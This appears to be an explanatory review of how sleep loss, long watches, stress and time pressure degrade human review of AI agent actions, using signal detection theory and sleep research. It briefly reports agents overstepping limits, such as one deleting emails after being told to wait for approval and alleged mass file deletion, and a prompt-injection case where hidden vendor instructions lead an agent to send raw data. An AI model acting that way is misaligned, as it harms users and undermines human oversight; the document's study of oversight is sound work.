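# How fatigue, stress and time pressure affect human review of AI actions

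## What does a human reviewer of AI actions do, and what can wear the reviewer down?

In human review of AI actions, a person checks what an AI system does, before or while it happens, and can refuse or stop it. This matters most for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model inside software that lets it plan a step, act through tools such as a command line, observe the result and start again. Developers often make the agent pause during this loop and show an approval prompt, a request for a person to allow or refuse one action. Companies and lawmakers rely heavily on human review, but it works only as well as the reviewer, who may have slept badly or have forty prompts waiting. Discussions of the problem often fail to separate whether such strain harms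 the reviewer from whether it makes the review worse. Reviewers can suffer a good deal and still catch the dangerous actions, or feel fine and miss them.

Suppose an engineer near the end of a night shift has a coding agent tidying up a project. An earlier mistake has left a file named with a single tilde (~), and the agent asks permission to delete it. On the command line, an unquoted tilde means the user's home directory, so a command that looks like routine cleanup would erase everything in it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) includes a real deletion just like this one among its 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Deletions made up 39% of the 207 reports that involved confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Of the reports that showed whether recovery was possible, 40% described losses that the user could not fully undo.

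Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, shows roughly what the engineer would see: a short description, the command, the question "Do you want to proceed?" and a list of answers. Three of the four answers in the documented example allow the command.

### Four steps of review

To answer that prompt properly, the engineer has to notice that the request deserves attention, understand what the command would do, judge whether that is acceptable and, if it isn't, refuse. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight in much the same way, into monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, though its scheme also covers whole organisations.

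To notice a problem, a reviewer has to stay attentive to rare events. The tilde is a one-character warning sign, and it appears in the same box as the last fifty harmless requests. Gaube and colleagues point out that even an alert reviewer can miss a cue if the layout is poor or the cue is on screen too briefly.

To understand an action, a reviewer needs knowledge and often working memory, the capacity to hold several facts in mind at once. The tilde example requires only one fact about the command line. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a harder case in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent, misled by instructions hidden in a vendor's note, copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted,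 and the file name is unremarkable. The reviewer can see the problem only by connecting the file with its origin and with the user's first instruction. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current interfaces do little to help reviewers keep track of plans, past actions and the present state.

Judging an action means comparing its likely effect with what the user wanted and considering how bad a mistake would be. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, interferes with this step. For example, the engineer sees the tilde and briefly doubts the command, but accepts the agent's tidy description anyway. Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether this has happened. In the experiment behind *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an agent on programming tasks, and they were often highly confident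 while missing defects that gave no visible sign of failure. Some ran only generic checks, and some misread evidence of the defect.

To refuse an AI action, a reviewer needs authority, a control that works, enough time, and some willingness to hold up the job. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a case from February 2026 in which only the working control was missing. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had told an agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for approval, but it started deleting them. Yue saw this, knew it was wrong and told the agent to stop. This did not work from a phone, so Yue had to run to the computer, as a better-rested reviewer would also have had to do.

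### Approving beforehand and supervising

By then Yue was supervising a running system, which is a different job from answering a prompt. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person who approves each action to a gate, since nothing happens without that person's answer. A supervisor is more like a switch: the system runs by default and the person can interrupt it. (Engineers often call these positions "in the loop" and "on the loop".)

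If the engineer nods off in front of the approval prompt, the home directory survives because the agent is still waiting, but if a supervisor nods off, the deletion goes ahead. The weak point of an approval gate is that the reviewer may approve an action absent-mindedly, while supervision depends on sustained watching and quick reactions. The faster the agent acts, the quicker those reactions must be. In TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, a developer alleges that Claude Code removed 48,218 files in that time. If it deleted them at an even rate, a supervisor who took ten seconds to react would have lost about 4,700 of them.

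Practice is moving away from having people approve every action. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people cannot approve each action once agents carry out long chains of them, so the document also lists monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight. Anthropic now starts ordinary interactive Claude Code sessions in "auto mode", in which a second model reviews actions in the person's place. A manual mode still requires the person's approval for most edits and commands. Engineers who review actions this way have therefore chosen to do so or have employers who require it.

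### Six kinds of strain

Researchers distinguish at least six conditions that can wear a reviewer down, most of which people would simply call being "tired" or "stressed". These conditions act over very different timescales.

Fatigue, in the sense of reduced alertness, can come from lost sleep, the body clock or long work on one task. The effects of lost sleep grow with the hours awake and build up over successive short nights, and a single good night may not clear them. The body clock lowers alertness at certain times every day, even in someone who has slept well. In people who are active by day, alertness is lowest between roughly three and six in the morning, with a smaller dip in the early afternoon. Long work on one task reduces attention within a single sitting. On monotonous watches, people often begin to miss rare events within the first half hour, a decline that psychologists call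 the vigilance decrement. A break restores much of the lost attention.

Acute stress is a short-lived response of body and mind to threat or overload. The heart speeds up within seconds, the hormone cortisol peaks perhaps twenty or thirty minutes later, and the response usually fades over the next hour or so. Time pressure means the task allows the reviewer less time than a proper review takes. It ends when the deadline passes, and a calm, practised reviewer can work under it without feeling stressed. Burnout is a combination of exhaustion, cynicism and a sense of doing the job badly. It lasts for months or years, and a free weekend does not cure it. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire.

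We can learn little about one of these conditions from evidence about another, partly because they affect different steps of the review. A sleepy reviewer may never notice the tilde, while a frightened one may notice it at once and take in little else. Burnout could make reviewers less willing to refuse an action even if they still notice and understand the problem, and a test of alertness would not detect this. Time pressure mostly limits how much reviewers understand, and the size of the effect depends on what they have to read. Hossain and colleagues found that the median decision took about 16 seconds with an ordinary prompt and 33 seconds with a screen that spelled out the consequences. A limit of 20 seconds would allow most of the first group's decisions to finish but interrupt more than half of the second group's, without changing anyone's alertness.

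On real shifts, these conditions also occur together. At five in the morning, the engineer may have been awake for twenty hours and at the same screen for ten. If a field study found worse review at that hour, researchers could not tell whether the cause was lost sleep, the body clock or the long hours at the screen. Laboratory experiments can vary one condition and hold the others constant, which is why so much of the evidence on strain comes from tasks unrelated to AI.

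### Telling lost ability from readiness to approve

If a strained reviewer lets more dangerous actions through, the reviewer may have become worse at telling them from harmless ones, or may see the danger as well as before but need more of it before refusing. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as picking out a faint tone in noise, distinguishes these two possibilities. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied it to people who check AI outputs in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*.

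The theory assumes that every action gives the reviewer some impression of danger. Dangerous actions give stronger impressions on average, but the two kinds overlap, so their impressions form two overlapping bell curves. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the curves in standard deviations; at zero the reviewer is guessing. The criterion, c, is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer starts to refuse, measured from the midpoint between the peaks. Both follow from two observable shares: the catch rate (dangerous actions refused) and the false alarm rate (harmless actions refused). *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas for the checking of AI-assisted work, and they carry over directly:

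$$d' = z(\text{catch rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(\text{catch rate}) + z(\text{false alarm rate})\,]$$

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, 16% about −1 and 2% about −2. A positive c means the reviewer leans towards approving.

Take three invented reviewers, Ada, Ben and Cleo, who each see 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous.

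| Reviewer | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c | Dangerous actions allowed (of 10) | Harmless actions refused (of 990) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 84% | 16% | about 2 | 0 | about 2 | about 158 |
| Ben | 50% | 2% | about 2 | about 1 | 5 | about 20 |
| Cleo | 50% | 16% | about 1 | about 0.5 | 5 | about 158 |

Ben and Cleo miss the same number of dangerous actions, so the catch rate alone cannot distinguish them. Overall accuracy is misleading here. Ben answers 97.5% of requests correctly and looks like the best of the three, while Ada and Cleo both score about 84%, even though Cleo lets through about three times as many dangerous actions as Ada. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the same criticism of research on AI-assisted decisions, where accuracy can hide a shift in how much evidence people require.

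Ben can still tell danger from safety as well as Ada can, but has become more willing to approve actions. If Ben's criterion moved back to zero, Ben's results would match Ada's almost exactly, so the remedy is to address whatever raised it, such as a manager who counts delays or a long run of harmless prompts. Cleo has become worse at telling danger from safety. Telling Cleo to be more suspicious would raise the catch rate to Ada's 84%, but Cleo would then refuse half of all harmless actions, which few workplaces would tolerate for long. Cleo needs sleep or a break if fatigue is the cause, and otherwise a clearer prompt or a colleague to take over.

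A criterion above zero is not a fault in itself. The best setting depends on how rare danger is and on what hangs on each answer:

$$\beta^{*} = \frac{P(\text{harmless})}{P(\text{dangerous})} \times \frac{\text{stakes of a harmless action}}{\text{stakes of a dangerous one}}$$

The stakes are the value of the right answer plus the loss from the wrong one. The reviewer should refuse an action when a dangerous action would be at least β\* times as likely as a harmless one to give the same impression. Ben's own threshold is about eight. With 99 harmless actions for every dangerous one, that is right if the stakes of a dangerous action are about twelve times those of a harmless one. A threshold of eight may be reasonable when the risk is a mislaid log file, but it is far too lax when the risk is losing a home directory that has no backup.

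A reviewer's discrimination and bias can change together. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions, using four versions of the approval screen. People with the ordinary prompt refused 45% of unsafe requests and 8% of harmless ones. People whose screen spelled out the combined consequence of the agent's steps refused 76% and 14%. Calculated from these pooled group rates, d′ was about 1.3 with the ordinary prompt and 1.8 with the fuller screen, while c was about 0.75 and 0.2. People with the fuller screen therefore discriminated better and were also more suspicious. The study did not vary sleep or stress, and half of all requests were unsafe, a far higher share than the engineer would ever meet. Because dangerous actions are rare at work, reviewers are also harder to measure there. A reviewer who has met four dangerous actions and refused them all has a catch rate of 100%,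 for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to the count and one to the total, which gives 90%, but four cases are still little evidence for judging a reviewer.

### How direct the evidence is

The most direct evidence comes from people who review AI agents, since they do the task in question. But findings about code review do not necessarily apply to approval prompts. In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all generated code often approved some type of agent action without close review. Records from ordinary work also seldom show which actions were dangerous. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) documents a rising approval rate among 400 repeat reviewers of agent-written code, but the rise is equally consistent with reviewers becoming more lenient, reviewers becoming worse at spotting problems,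 or the code improving.

People who decide with AI advice are the next closest comparison to reviewers of AI actions. They feel the same pull towards the machine's answer, but they make the decision themselves, and no process continues without them. Drone crews are less similar. They work long shifts at screens with lethal consequences, but they operate their aircraft more than they check its choices, and a survey of their exhaustion measures harm to the crew rather than the quality of their judgment. Soldiers in combat show the effects of severe stress on people who also face moral decisions, but they have no AI system to overrule, and the evidence of how they behaved is often only their own account.

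Of the people studied, laboratory volunteers kept awake overnight do work least like the engineer's. Their task may be as simple as pressing a button when a light appears. But when experimenters randomly assign who sleeps, they can conclude that lost sleep caused the lapses, which they could not do from a survey of soldiers or drone crews. Simulations don't belong in this ranking. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a mathematical model of a reviewer who tires. The model is useful for working out what would follow if people tire in a given way, but it is not evidence that they do.

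## How do lost sleep and long watches weaken attention?

Sleep researchers usually explain sleepiness as the product of two processes. Borbély (2022), in *The two‐process model of sleep regulation*, traces this account to animal experiments more than forty years ago. One process is a pressure to sleep, which builds while a person is awake and falls during sleep. The other is a daily rhythm, driven by a clock in the brain, which promotes wakefulness at some hours and sleep at others. Van Dongen and Dinges (2005), in *Sleep, Circadian Rhythms, and Psychomotor Vigilance*, estimate alertness roughly as the clock's push for wakefulness minus the pressure to sleep. Both rise through an ordinary day, so alertness stays fairly steady from morning to evening. Late at night the clock stops promoting wakefulness while the pressure to sleep keeps building, so anyone still awake quickly becomes sleepy.

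To separate the two processes, researchers later put volunteers on artificial days of 28 hours or more, so that each hour of the body clock coincided with many different lengths of time awake. *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model* (Dijk, 2026) reports that the push for wakefulness peaks at about ten in the evening, much later than the original model assumed, and that the drive for sleep peaks at about five or six in the morning. The two processes also do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. On a test of matching symbols to digits, people who had been awake for 25 hours did only slightly worse than usual at ten in the evening, and people tested at six in the morning after five to ten hours awake also did fairly well. But at six in the morning after 20 to 25 hours awake, people performed very poorly. The engineer reading approval prompts at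 five in the morning after twenty hours awake is therefore working at close to the worst combination of time of day and time awake.

### What a lapse is

The standard measure of attention in sleepy people is the psychomotor vigilance test, or PVT. A person watches a small display for ten minutes. A millisecond counter starts at unpredictable intervals of two to ten seconds, and the person presses a button to stop it. A rested adult takes about 300 milliseconds. Researchers count any response slower than 500 milliseconds as a lapse. The test requires no skill and people hardly improve with practice, so a change in results from one day to the next is unlikely to reflect learning.

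Some lapses last barely half a second, and others last more than ten seconds. *Age-related vulnerability to sleep deprivation is task dependent* treats lapses longer than three seconds as brief episodes of sleep, because the person's eyes are closed in about 95% of them. These episodes matter most when someone is supervising a running agent, because the agent does not wait for an answer.

### Short nights

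Sleeping six hours a night is more common among reviewers than staying up for three days. In a classic experiment published in 2003, Van Dongen, Dinges and colleagues kept healthy adults in a laboratory and randomly assigned them four, six or eight hours in bed for 14 nights, testing them every two hours through the day. *Behavioral and Physiological Consequences of Sleep Restriction* (Banks and Dinges, 2007) reports that by the seventh day the six-hour group averaged 54 lapses a day, or six per test. The PVT presents about ten signals a minute, so they answered roughly one signal in sixteen late or not at all. *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (Belenky, Wesensten and colleagues, 2003) describes a similar one-week experiment with 66 people who held commercial driving licences.

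| Length of experiment | Hours in bed | People | Lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nights | 4 | 13 | Rose, to about 70 a day by day 7 |
| 14 nights | 6 | 13 | Rose, to about 54 a day by day 7 |
| 14 nights | 8 | 9 | No reliable rise |
| 7 nights | 3 | 18 | Rose steadily |
| 7 nights | 5 | 16 | Rose, clearly so by day 6 |
| 7 nights | 7 | 16 | No rise |
| 7 nights | 9 | 16 | No rise |

These are hours in bed, and people slept somewhat less. In the one-week experiment, those with seven hours in bed slept about 6.3.

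Soon's *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* (2026), a summary by a company in the shift-scheduling business, reports that after two weeks, the six-hour group in the experiment lapsed about as often as people who had missed one night of sleep. The four-hour group did as badly as people who had missed two nights, a result often wrongly attributed to the six-hour group. The benchmark came from a separate group of volunteers who went without sleep, and the researchers had not randomised people between that group and the others.

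The two experiments differ on whether the decline levels off. In the two-week experiment lapses kept accumulating, while Belenky and colleagues saw response speed in the five- and seven-hour groups fall and then apparently settle. More recent data suggest that a week is too short to tell. In *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction*, lapses in a five-hour group increased more than two and a half times as fast in the second week as in the first, while lapses in a 6.5-hour group kept rising at about the same rate. Recovery is also slow. After three nights of eight hours in bed, Belenky and colleagues' three- and five-hour groups still lapsed more than they had at the start, so an ordinary weekend might not be enough to recover from a week of short sleep.

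People on short sleep are poor judges of how impaired they are. In the two-week experiment, sleepiness ratings jumped after the first short nights and then barely moved, while lapses kept increasing. The four-hour group lapsed more than the six-hour group, but its sleepiness ratings were not reliably higher. According to Soon, ratings on a seven-point scale rose by about one point over the 14 short nights, compared with more than two points over three days without sleep. A reviewer who has slept six hours a night for two weeks may honestly report being a little tired and otherwise fine.

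The time of day can also hide the effects of lost sleep. *Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance Using Self-Reported Alertness* compares people on chronically short sleep with a control group. At the best combination of body clock and hours awake, the short sleepers averaged 297 milliseconds on the PVT, compared with 306 for the controls, and rated themselves as more alert. At the worst combination, they averaged 2,614 milliseconds and the controls 571, though individuals varied enormously. A reviewer who feels alert at nine in the evening therefore has little evidence of how well they will perform at five the next morning.

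Lost sleep weakens some people's attention much more than others', and these differences are stable. Van Dongen and Dinges describe 19 people who stayed awake for 36 hours on two occasions, weeks apart. Consistent differences between people accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in their lapses. The people who lapsed most were not necessarily those who did worst on other tasks. Performance while rested was also a weak guide to who would cope, so an employer can't pick out the resilient reviewers by testing everyone when they are rested.

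### When the rule changes

The PVT requires almost no thought, but a reviewer has to read, compare and judge. These abilities hold up better than the lapses might suggest. Dijk notes that lost sleep affects simple alertness much more than working memory. The effect was also modest when Todd Maddox and David Schnyer had 49 West Point cadets sort items into categories in two sessions a day apart. UT News' *Sleep Deprivation Negatively Affects Split-Second Decision Making, Study Shows* reports that accuracy fell from 73.1% to 70.7% among the 21 cadets who stayed awake and rose from 74% to 78.3% among those who slept. Most of the difference between the groups came from the improvement that the sleepless cadets missed.

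Paul Whitney and colleagues at Washington State University suspected that such tasks left out an important part of real accidents, in which the situation changes and people have to notice. In the experiment behind *Feedback Blunting* (2015), they randomly chose 13 of 26 volunteers to stay awake for 62 hours. The volunteers saw numbers one at a time and had less than a second to respond or hold back. They could learn which numbers required a response only from the pretend money they won or lost. Once they had mostly learned the rule, the experimenters reversed it without telling them. Ferguson reports in *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis* that rested people caught on within 8 to 16 numbers, while the sleep-deprived people still had almost no success after 40.

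The sleep-deprived volunteers had more lapses in attention, but the lapses did not account for their failure to adapt, and they did not score significantly worse on a separate working-memory test. However, their reactions to wins and losses, which the researchers measured through small changes in the skin's electrical conductance, were weaker. In a later experiment, researchers imitated lapses by hiding some of the numbers or some of the feedback from well-rested people, but this did not reproduce the same pattern. *Temporary amnesia from sleep loss* suggests one explanation, that sleep-deprived people have trouble linking a choice to its outcome. They may see that they lost money without firmly connecting the loss to what they just did.

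This is worrying because a reviewer who sees a long run of harmless requests also learns a rule, which is to approve them. Suppose the agent then reads a file containing hidden instructions from an attacker and begins to follow them. Its requests look much as before, but the reviewer should no longer approve them. There may be a warning, such as an odd error message or a missing file, that might well make a rested reviewer stop and look. A reviewer as sleep-deprived as the volunteers might see the same warning and keep approving.

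The volunteers' situation differs from a reviewer's in two ways. Few people work for 62 hours without sleep, and the volunteers got feedback after every choice, while a reviewer may get none until an approved action has deleted the home directory. Better use of feedback could therefore prevent the next several bad approvals but not the first.

Milder sleep loss seems to cause related problems. In *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making*, people used negative feedback less well as early as eight hours into the deprivation period, before their vigilant attention consistently fell. In *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating*, repeated short nights had a more selective effect. People still responded to immediate rewards but put less effort into combining results over several rounds.

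A short sleep may also restore speed before accuracy. In *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation*, 40 people stayed awake for 40 hours and then had three hours in bed. Their reaction times recovered, but they still responded early or failed to hold back too often. These errors disappeared after a further night of eight hours in bed. An on-call reviewer who has had three hours' sleep might therefore answer prompts at a normal pace but still approve too hastily.

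### Long watches

Lost sleep and long work on one task worsen each other's effects on attention. Van Dongen and Dinges point out that a 20-minute psychomotor vigilance task produces far more than twice as many lapses as a 10-minute one. In *Regular napping mitigates the onset of cognitive fatigue*, people who had built up a sleep debt during the week reacted as quickly as the control group in the first ten minutes of testing on Friday, but more slowly in the last ten. A quick alertness check at the start of a shift could easily miss this later slowing.

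Attention also fades in people who have slept well. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on long patrols began to miss contacts. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist in Cambridge, built a test from a blank clock face with a single hand that moved one step each second. Twelve times in every half hour, at irregular intervals, the hand jumped two steps, and the observer had to press a key. In his results, published in 1948, observers missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and about 26% in the second. After that the miss rate hardly rose, ending at about 28%.

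Psychologists still disagree about what causes this vigilance decrement. Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued in 2008 that watching for rare events is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. People do rate dull watches as demanding and stressful. In a 1979 experiment, Parasuraman found that observers became worse at telling signals from other events when events came quickly and each had to be compared with a standard held in memory. Checking an agent's actions against an instruction from an hour ago makes a similar demand on memory, although reviewers at an approval prompt can usually set their own pace.

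Mind-wandering tends to increase during a watch, and other psychologists think people miss signals because they get bored and their thoughts drift. However, if monotony were the whole explanation, a more demanding task should hold attention better, and Parasuraman's experiment suggests the opposite.

Some of the decrement may come from a change in expectations rather than a loss of ability. Observers may start a watch expecting many signals, discover that there are few, and begin to require stronger evidence before pressing the key. Colquhoun and Baddeley found support for this idea in 1964 by varying how often signals appeared in practice. People who had practised with frequent signals showed a steeper decline on the real watch than people who had practised with rare ones. Training reviewers on examples full of dangerous actions could therefore lead them and their managers to overestimate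 how well they will perform at work.

Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani tested these possibilities against each other in 2021 using signals of varying difficulty. People whose minds are elsewhere miss even obvious signals, while those who have only become more cautious about reporting a signal miss only borderline ones. The researchers found evidence of lapses, poorer discrimination and a stricter criterion in the same watch. A manager who sees the catch rate fall in the second hour therefore can't assume that any one of these is responsible.

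### When danger is very rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even without a long watch. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Experts show the same effect. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added test mammograms to radiologists' ordinary work, where cancer is rare, and reported in 2013 that the radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a set where half showed cancer, they missed about 12%.

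Dangerous AI actions may be rarer than one in a hundred. In 2014, Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs studied much rarer targets, using data from a phone game in which players screen luggage. Players found about 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only about 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%.

Much of this effect comes from the criterion. In later experiments by Wolfe's group, people searching for rare targets also raised fewer false alarms, while their discrimination changed little. Signal detection theory shows how strong the temptation is. In the bell-curve model from the previous section, the best criterion is

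$$c^{*} = \frac{\ln \beta^{*}}{d'}$$

Suppose wrong approvals and wrong refusals are equally bad, and the reviewer is Ada, our invented reviewer with a d′ of 2. If half of all actions are dangerous, β\* is 1, the best criterion is 0, and Ada catches 84% of the dangerous actions. If one action in a hundred is dangerous, β\* is 99 and the best criterion is about 2.3. Ada then catches only about 10% of the dangerous actions, but still answers 99% of all requests correctly. The people in these experiments shifted their criteria in the same direction, but much less.

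High stakes push the best criterion the other way, and it returns to 0 if the stakes are 99 times higher for a dangerous action. But reviewers are reminded on every prompt that dangerous actions are rare, and they almost never experience the high stakes. Because of this rarity, people would probably catch a smaller share of dangerous actions at work than in experiments where half the requests are unsafe, as in the study by Hossain and colleagues.

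### Decision fatigue

Decision fatigue is the claim that making many choices in a row wears people down until they fall back on the easiest or most familiar answer. The best-known evidence comes from a 2011 study by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso, who analysed 1,112 Israeli parole board rulings by eight judges. The share of favourable rulings was about 65% just after a food break, fell nearly to zero by the end of a session, and returned to about 65% after the next break. Refusing parole leaves the prisoner where they are, so the researchers suggested that tired judges were choosing the default.

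Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard soon objected that the cases did not come up in random order. Boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without lawyers usually went last. Those prisoners won about 15% of the time, against 35% for prisoners with lawyers. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they took legal representation into account. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner used simulations to show that judges planning around their breaks could produce at least part of the drop. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case shortly before lunch will leave mostly refusals for the end of the session. The order of the cases makes the study weak evidence for decision fatigue.

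The theory behind decision fatigue has also found little support in large tests. It holds that self-control draws on a limited store, which one demanding task can deplete before the next. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested this on more than 2,000 people and found an effect close to zero. A 2021 test by 36 laboratories found a very small effect at most.

Field studies of medical staff have given mixed results. Jeffrey Linder and colleagues found in 2014 that doctors became more likely to prescribe antibiotics for respiratory infections as a clinic session went on. A 2019 study by Julia Allan and colleagues covered about 4,000 calls to nurses on a Scottish health line. The odds that a nurse would send the caller to see someone the same day rose by about 20% for each hour since the nurse's last break. The much larger Swedish study *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from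 healthcare* (2025) found no such drift in medical staff's decisions on a telephone advice line. It used an analysis fixed in advance, and the data favoured no effect by more than twenty to one.

Even the positive findings don't let us predict what a tired reviewer of AI actions would do. The judges became more likely to refuse, the doctors to prescribe and the nurses to refer callers onwards. Researchers can describe each of these as the easy option after the fact. At an approval prompt, the easy option might be to allow the action and dismiss the prompt, or to refuse it and avoid blame. If reviewers do approve more actions as a long session goes on, declining vigilance and the rarity of dangerous actions are better-supported explanations than decision fatigue.

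## Does lost sleep change moral decisions?

A reviewer who notices the stray tilde and understands the command still has to judge whether the deletion is acceptable. Lost sleep weakens attention, but that doesn't mean it also changes this judgment. Psychologists have studied this question by giving sleepy people moral dilemmas or opportunities to cheat.

Experiments on sleep loss and moral decisions measure four things: how fast people decide, what kind of reasons they find important, whether they cheat for their own benefit, and what they choose when only other people stand to gain or lose. A reviewer who takes ten seconds longer over a prompt has a very different problem from one who lies about having read it, but news reports tend to describe a change in any of the four as a loss of moral judgment.

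### Two nights without sleep

William Killgore and colleagues at the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research ran the most severe of these experiments, keeping 26 healthy adults awake for 53 hours (*The effects of 53 hours of sleep deprivation on moral judgment*, 2007). The volunteers judged whether courses of action were appropriate in various problems, once while rested and again at the end. Some problems had no moral content, some were moral but "impersonal", and the rest were "personal", meaning emotionally charged.

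The standard examples of the two types of moral dilemma involve a runaway trolley about to kill five workmen. In the impersonal version, pulling a lever sends the trolley onto a sidetrack, where it kills one workman. In the personal version, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. People respond very differently to the two versions, even though both sacrifice one person to save five. *Daytime REM sleep affects emotional experience but not decision choices* (Cellini, Lotto and colleagues, 2017) put dilemmas of both types to 60 students. At the first sitting, about 59% of answers to lever-type dilemmas favoured the sacrifice, compared with about 10% for footbridge-type ones.

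After 53 hours awake, Killgore's volunteers took significantly longer over the personal dilemmas, while their speed on the other problems did not reliably change. General sluggishness should have slowed their answers to all the problems, so the researchers suggest that sleep-deprived people have trouble combining emotion with reasoning. The volunteers always took the rested test first, so practice may have hidden some of the slowing. Practice usually makes people faster, and it seems to have done so for Cellini and colleagues' students at their second sitting. Some of Killgore's volunteers had taken caffeine, but it made no apparent difference to their decisions, according to VOA News' *Lack of Sleep Can Impair A Person's Moral Reasoning*.

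Lost sleep also affected the volunteers' willingness to accept solutions that violated their own moral beliefs, though less so in those who scored high on a questionnaire about emotional intelligence. Later accounts disagree about whether the decisions got worse. VOA News reported that the sleepless volunteers made poor choices. *Battlefield ethics training*, a 2014 paper on preparing soldiers for ethical decisions, cites the experiment as one in which lost sleep did not affect the quality of decisions.

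In a press release from the American Academy of Sleep Medicine, Killgore warned that the results did not show a decline in "morality" or in the quality of people's moral beliefs. They showed slower answers and a change in how permissive people were. This warning seems right, since the dilemmas have no agreed answers and a more permissive answer isn't necessarily worse. The sample of 26 is also small for working out which kinds of people change.

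One night without sleep may not be enough to slow decisions on personal moral dilemmas. In 2012, Daniela Tempesta and colleagues tested people, mostly female students, after 26 hours awake. Sunde, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work*, report that the participants were no slower on these dilemmas. However, Tempesta's group tested them at ten in the morning, well after the body clock's low point.

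### Five days on two and a half hours

In 2010, Olav Kjellevold Olsen, Ståle Pallesen and Jarle Eid published an experiment on the reasons behind people's moral decisions rather than the decisions themselves. They tested 71 Norwegian officer cadets both rested and after five days with about 2.5 hours of sleep a night. They used the Defining Issues Test, which builds on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that people's moral reasoning matures in stages.

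The current version of the test presents five dilemmas. In one, a father considers stealing food for a starving family from a rich man who is hoarding it. For each dilemma, people rate the importance of twelve considerations and then rank the top four. Some considerations appeal to personal interest, such as whether the father might get caught, while others appeal to laws and social order or to general principles of justice. A few sound impressive but mean nothing, and researchers can use them to identify people who pick whatever sounds clever.

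The top-ranked consideration earns four points, and the next ones earn three, two and one. Five dilemmas therefore give fifty points in total. The P-score is the percentage of points that go to considerations of principle:

$$P = 100 \times \frac{\text{points for considerations of principle}}{50}$$

A person can get a high P-score whether or not they think the father should steal the food, because the score depends only on which considerations they find important.

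The rested cadets had an average P-score of about 35. When they were short of sleep, their score fell and they gave more weight to rules. Sunde and colleagues describe this fall as proportionally considerably larger than the drop of about a tenth in their own study of night work. Olsen's doctoral thesis, *Are good leaders moral leaders?*, concludes that lost sleep is "a major threat to mature moral justice reasoning" in military operations.

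The P-scores of cadets who scored high when rested, averaging about 51, fell the most. One likely reason is that reasoning from principles takes effort. A person has to keep a principle in mind and work out what it implies for an unfamiliar case, while a rule often supplies an answer directly. People who seldom reason from principles when rested also have lower scores to begin with, so their scores have less room to fall.

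Part of the difference is probably a statistical effect, though, because scores vary from one test to the next and a group selected for high scores will include some people who scored unusually high that day. In Sunde and colleagues' data, stable differences between people made up about 70% of the variation left after adjusting for the time of testing. If that also held for the cadets, we should expect the high-scoring group to average only about 46 or 47 on a second test, even after a full night's sleep.

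Olsen, Pallesen and Espevik (2013), in *The impact of partial sleep deprivation on military naval officers' ability*, later tested whether cadets could foresee moral problems. They put 62 naval cadets through simulated combat missions, once rested and once after the same five days of short sleep. Just before each mission, the cadets had ten minutes to write down every moral and tactical problem that might arise. A typical moral problem was being unable to tell enemies from local people. Raters who didn't know which cadets were tired checked the answers.

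Rested cadets listed an average of 2.96 moral problems, and tired cadets listed 2.02, about a third fewer. The tired cadets also listed about a quarter fewer tactical problems, so the decline was not specific to moral problems. The average quality of the problems they listed did not reliably fall. Olsen and colleagues suggest that training had made the obvious problems almost automatic, so the cadets could still list them when tired. If so, a tired reviewer would still think of the standard dangers but be more likely to miss an unusual one.

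### Working through the night

Some reviewers of AI actions work night shifts, though few sleep only 2.5 hours a night for five days. Sunde and colleagues had 30 young adults, mostly university students, work two sets of three consecutive night shifts in a laboratory, four weeks apart. Each shift ran from 11 pm to 6:45 am. The participants slept at home and got about six hours after the first shift. They took the Defining Issues Test at 3:30 am on the second night of each set, and once more in the daytime after three nights of normal sleep.

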